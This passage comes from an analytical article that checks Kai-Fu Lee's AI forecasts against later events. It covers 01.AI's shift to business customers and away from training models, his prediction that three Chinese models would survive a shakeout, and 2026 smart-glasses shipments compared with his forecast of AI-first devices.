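01.AI's decisions in 2024 were more cautious than Lee's public forecast. In a January 2025 interview with the Chinese technology site 36Kr, translated as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, Lee said the company had seen "early on" that it would be hard to make money from consumer products in China in 2024. For that reason, he said, it had not spent money on attracting Chinese users. The company turned to business customers in the second half of 2024, within months of launching Wanzhi.

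Lee could have expected a great many people to use AI apps without expecting them to pay. But he didn't mention payment in the quoted forecast, and someone who read it in May 2024 might have thought it was a good time to start a consumer AI company in China.

01.AI's 2024 revenue exceeded 100 million yuan ($14 million). Between 20 and 30 per cent of it, or roughly $3 million to $4 million, came from consumer tools such as PopAi, which it sold abroad. The company was more successful at charging foreigners for software than at finding another way to earn money from Chinese users, which is what Lee expects the Chinese giants to do. His experience may be one reason he now expects the giants to succeed rather than start-ups like his own.

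In December 2024, 01.AI began moving the teams that trained its largest models to Alibaba. Lee denied rumours that he had sold the teams. After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese chief executives started asking for DeepSeek's models, and 01.AI adopted them as its "primary bet", according to The Decoder. The Next Web reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that the company has since stopped building foundation models and that about half its business is now outside China. Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI planned to list in Hong Kong in 2027, which is much better evidence of a listing than the profile on CEO Interviews.

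### Three survivors

Lee told Bloomberg Television in March 2025 that he expected three Chinese models to survive a shakeout that DeepSeek had set off. He named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). For the United States he named xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In TechNode's account of the forecast, the industry would consolidate around three major developers but leave room for smaller ones.

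He based this on cost. He told The Decoder that training a large model from scratch makes sense only for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and he thought ByteDance could "just" justify it. 01.AI couldn't, and Lee had announced two months earlier that it would stop training the largest models, so the forecast also made his own decision look inevitable.

Twenty-one months later, the shakeout has not happened:

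- Moonshot and Z.ai, neither of them on his list, took turns with Alibaba as China's top-scoring developer in the first half of 2026.
- Z.ai and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong. In July, Moonshot was planning to list at a valuation of $30 billion.
- Tencent and Meituan both released new models in 2026.

Lee was right that Chinese start-ups would be short of money. In November 2025 he doubted that any of them could raise even a tenth as much as OpenAI, according to an unofficial transcript by mvark (2025), *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*. Moonshot's planned valuation is less than a quarter of the cash OpenAI has left. Lee expected the lack of money to make competing an "uphill struggle", but Moonshot still released a model 4.4 months behind the American leaders. He seems to have underestimated how much a start-up could do with little money, even though he had been praising Chinese companies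 for doing a lot with little.

The forecast looks better for consumer products. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek are three of the most popular assistants in China. If Lee had said that three companies would win most of the users, rather than that three models would survive, this would be one of his better predictions. His forecast has no deadline, so he could still be proved right if the start-ups fail.

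### AI-first devices

In the interview with Olcott, Lee said that 2026 would be the year people "first see, touch, and buy an AI-first device". He called the phone "the wrong device" because it isn't always on or always listening. He wanted a device that would carry out tasks, but also take in what its owner saw and heard all day, store it for ever and reason about it. Ideally, nobody would notice the device.

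Phones can listen all day for a phrase such as "Hey Siri", but they spend much of the day in a pocket or bag, where the camera is blocked and the microphone picks up sound poorly. Glasses or a pendant would avoid this problem, but recording everything drains the battery, and some American states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording. Lee admitted to Bloomberg in November 2025 that the idea "gets a bit creepy".

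#### How many devices people bought

Smart glasses are the only candidates on sale in large numbers. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 127 per cent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026). Meta shipped 3.4 million of them.

Another firm, Counterpoint, found that shipments rose 263 per cent, as Tang (2026) reported in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*. Glasses without a display made up 96 per cent of Counterpoint's total, and Meta had 94 per cent of those, according to Horne (2026) in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Meta therefore had at least 90 per cent of the market by Counterpoint's definition, compared with 81 per cent by Omdia's.

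The research firm IDC recorded the first decline in Chinese shipments of smart eyewear in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026). Chinese shipments of glasses with speakers, or speakers and a camera, fell by 35 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Shipments of AI, XR Glasses Surge, Boosting Supply Chain Growth* (2026). Worldwide shipments of such glasses rose by 54 per cent, according to 每日经济新闻's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026).

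Chinese buyers seem to prefer glasses with a screen. Sales of all-in-one augmented-reality (AR) glasses, which show text or images in front of the eye, rose by 116 per cent in the third quarter, according to figures from the Chinese research firm CINNO reported in 观点网's *CINNO·XResearch：三季度国内消费级AI/AR设备销量24.0万台 同比增长10%* (2026). CINNO counted only 240,000 sales of AI and AR devices of all kinds that quarter.

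| Market | Type | Period in 2026 | Units | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | AI glasses | First half | 4.2 million | Omdia |
| World | Audio and audio-camera glasses | Second quarter | 2.49 million | IDC |
| China | Audio and audio-camera glasses | Second quarter | 332,000 | IDC |
| China | AI glasses without a screen | Third quarter | About 53,000 | CINNO |
| China | All-in-one AR glasses | Third quarter | About 82,000 | CINNO |

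IDC's Chinese figure is probably so much higher than CINNO's because it includes audio glasses with no AI assistant. IDC also published a larger world total, 7.1 million for the first half, but that includes virtual-reality headsets, so it isn't a figure for AI glasses alone. None of these figures covers pendants or voice recorders, or gives sales in the United States separately.

#### Whether they fit his description

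Meta's glasses have microphones, a camera and an assistant, but they were not new in 2026, since the Ray-Ban Meta model went on sale in 2023. That model normally responds to a spoken phrase or a button press, and doesn't keep a record of its owner's whole day. Many people may buy the glasses to take photos or listen to music, and sales figures don't measure how often buyers use the AI.

Other devices have some of the qualities Lee wanted:

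- **Plaud's recorder** "listens all the time", Lee told Bloomberg, but he described nothing that it does on the owner's behalf. It was also on sale before 2026.
- **Humane's AI Pin**, a small computer worn on clothing, was built around a voice assistant. The American start-up began selling it in 2024 and gave up within a year.
- **The ZTE phone** with ByteDance's Doubao assistant could carry out tasks in other apps, but it is a phone, and it came out in December 2025.

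OpenAI's first device may come closest. Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026) describes a speaker with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. In August, Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* described it as an "AI-first computer" that would cost more than $300 and might launch in 2027. The delay had been expected since February, when MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) gave early 2027 as the launch date.

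Lee's forecast therefore fails on either reading. If Plaud's recorder or Meta's glasses count, AI-first devices were already on sale before 2026. If the device has to listen all day, remember everything and carry out tasks, no widely sold product did so by early December. He was right that many more people would buy AI hardware, though he presented 2026 as a beginning, not a year of growth.

The sales also count against a bolder claim Lee made in November 2025, that success for Chinese hardware was "much, much more likely" than great Chinese consumer apps. He reasoned that small devices are cheaper to build in China and that manufacturers there can improve them faster. An American company sold most of the glasses, although China supplies many of the components. Devices are part of consumer AI, so this counts against the main forecast too.

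### Is there a pattern?

Lee tends to expect Chinese products to spread sooner than they do and AI technology to advance more slowly than it does. He predicted the app explosion for 2024, but most of the growth came in 2025, and he expected Chinese software to reach half the world by about 2024. In 2018, he doubted that another breakthrough would come soon and was "pretty confident" that AI would not reach human intelligence within 20 years. He told Olcott that the past three years had surprised him because he had expected that much progress to take ten or 20 years.

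Lee's forecasts have been early partly because of how he words them. If someone predicts that something that hasn't happened yet will happen this year, the forecast can fail only if it happens later or never, so any miss makes even an unbiased forecaster look early.

His wrong forecasts about which country would do well are more informative. He was too hopeful about Chinese software abroad and Chinese hardware, and in 2018 he gave too much weight to Chinese data. He has been more reliable when predicting that China would trail, as he did for business AI in 2018 and enterprise adoption in 2026. The main exception is perception AI, where China led as he expected.

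Several forecasts also suited what Lee was doing at the time. He predicted an app boom while launching an app, and new devices while his fund was investing in them. After his own company stopped training models, he said that few companies could afford to train them. The consumer AI forecast fits this pattern less well, because 01.AI had mostly left the consumer market.

Lee's record is too short to show precisely how much to discount his forecasts. It contains six forecasts and four estimates from one book, and the four estimates share most of their assumptions. Two of the six forecasts are unresolved, and those for 2024 and 2025 differ little except in the year. Lee speaks in public often, and journalists are more likely to remember his bold predictions than his careful ones. The record best supports caution about his dates, which matters a good deal for a forecast that gave China less than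 a year to take the lead.
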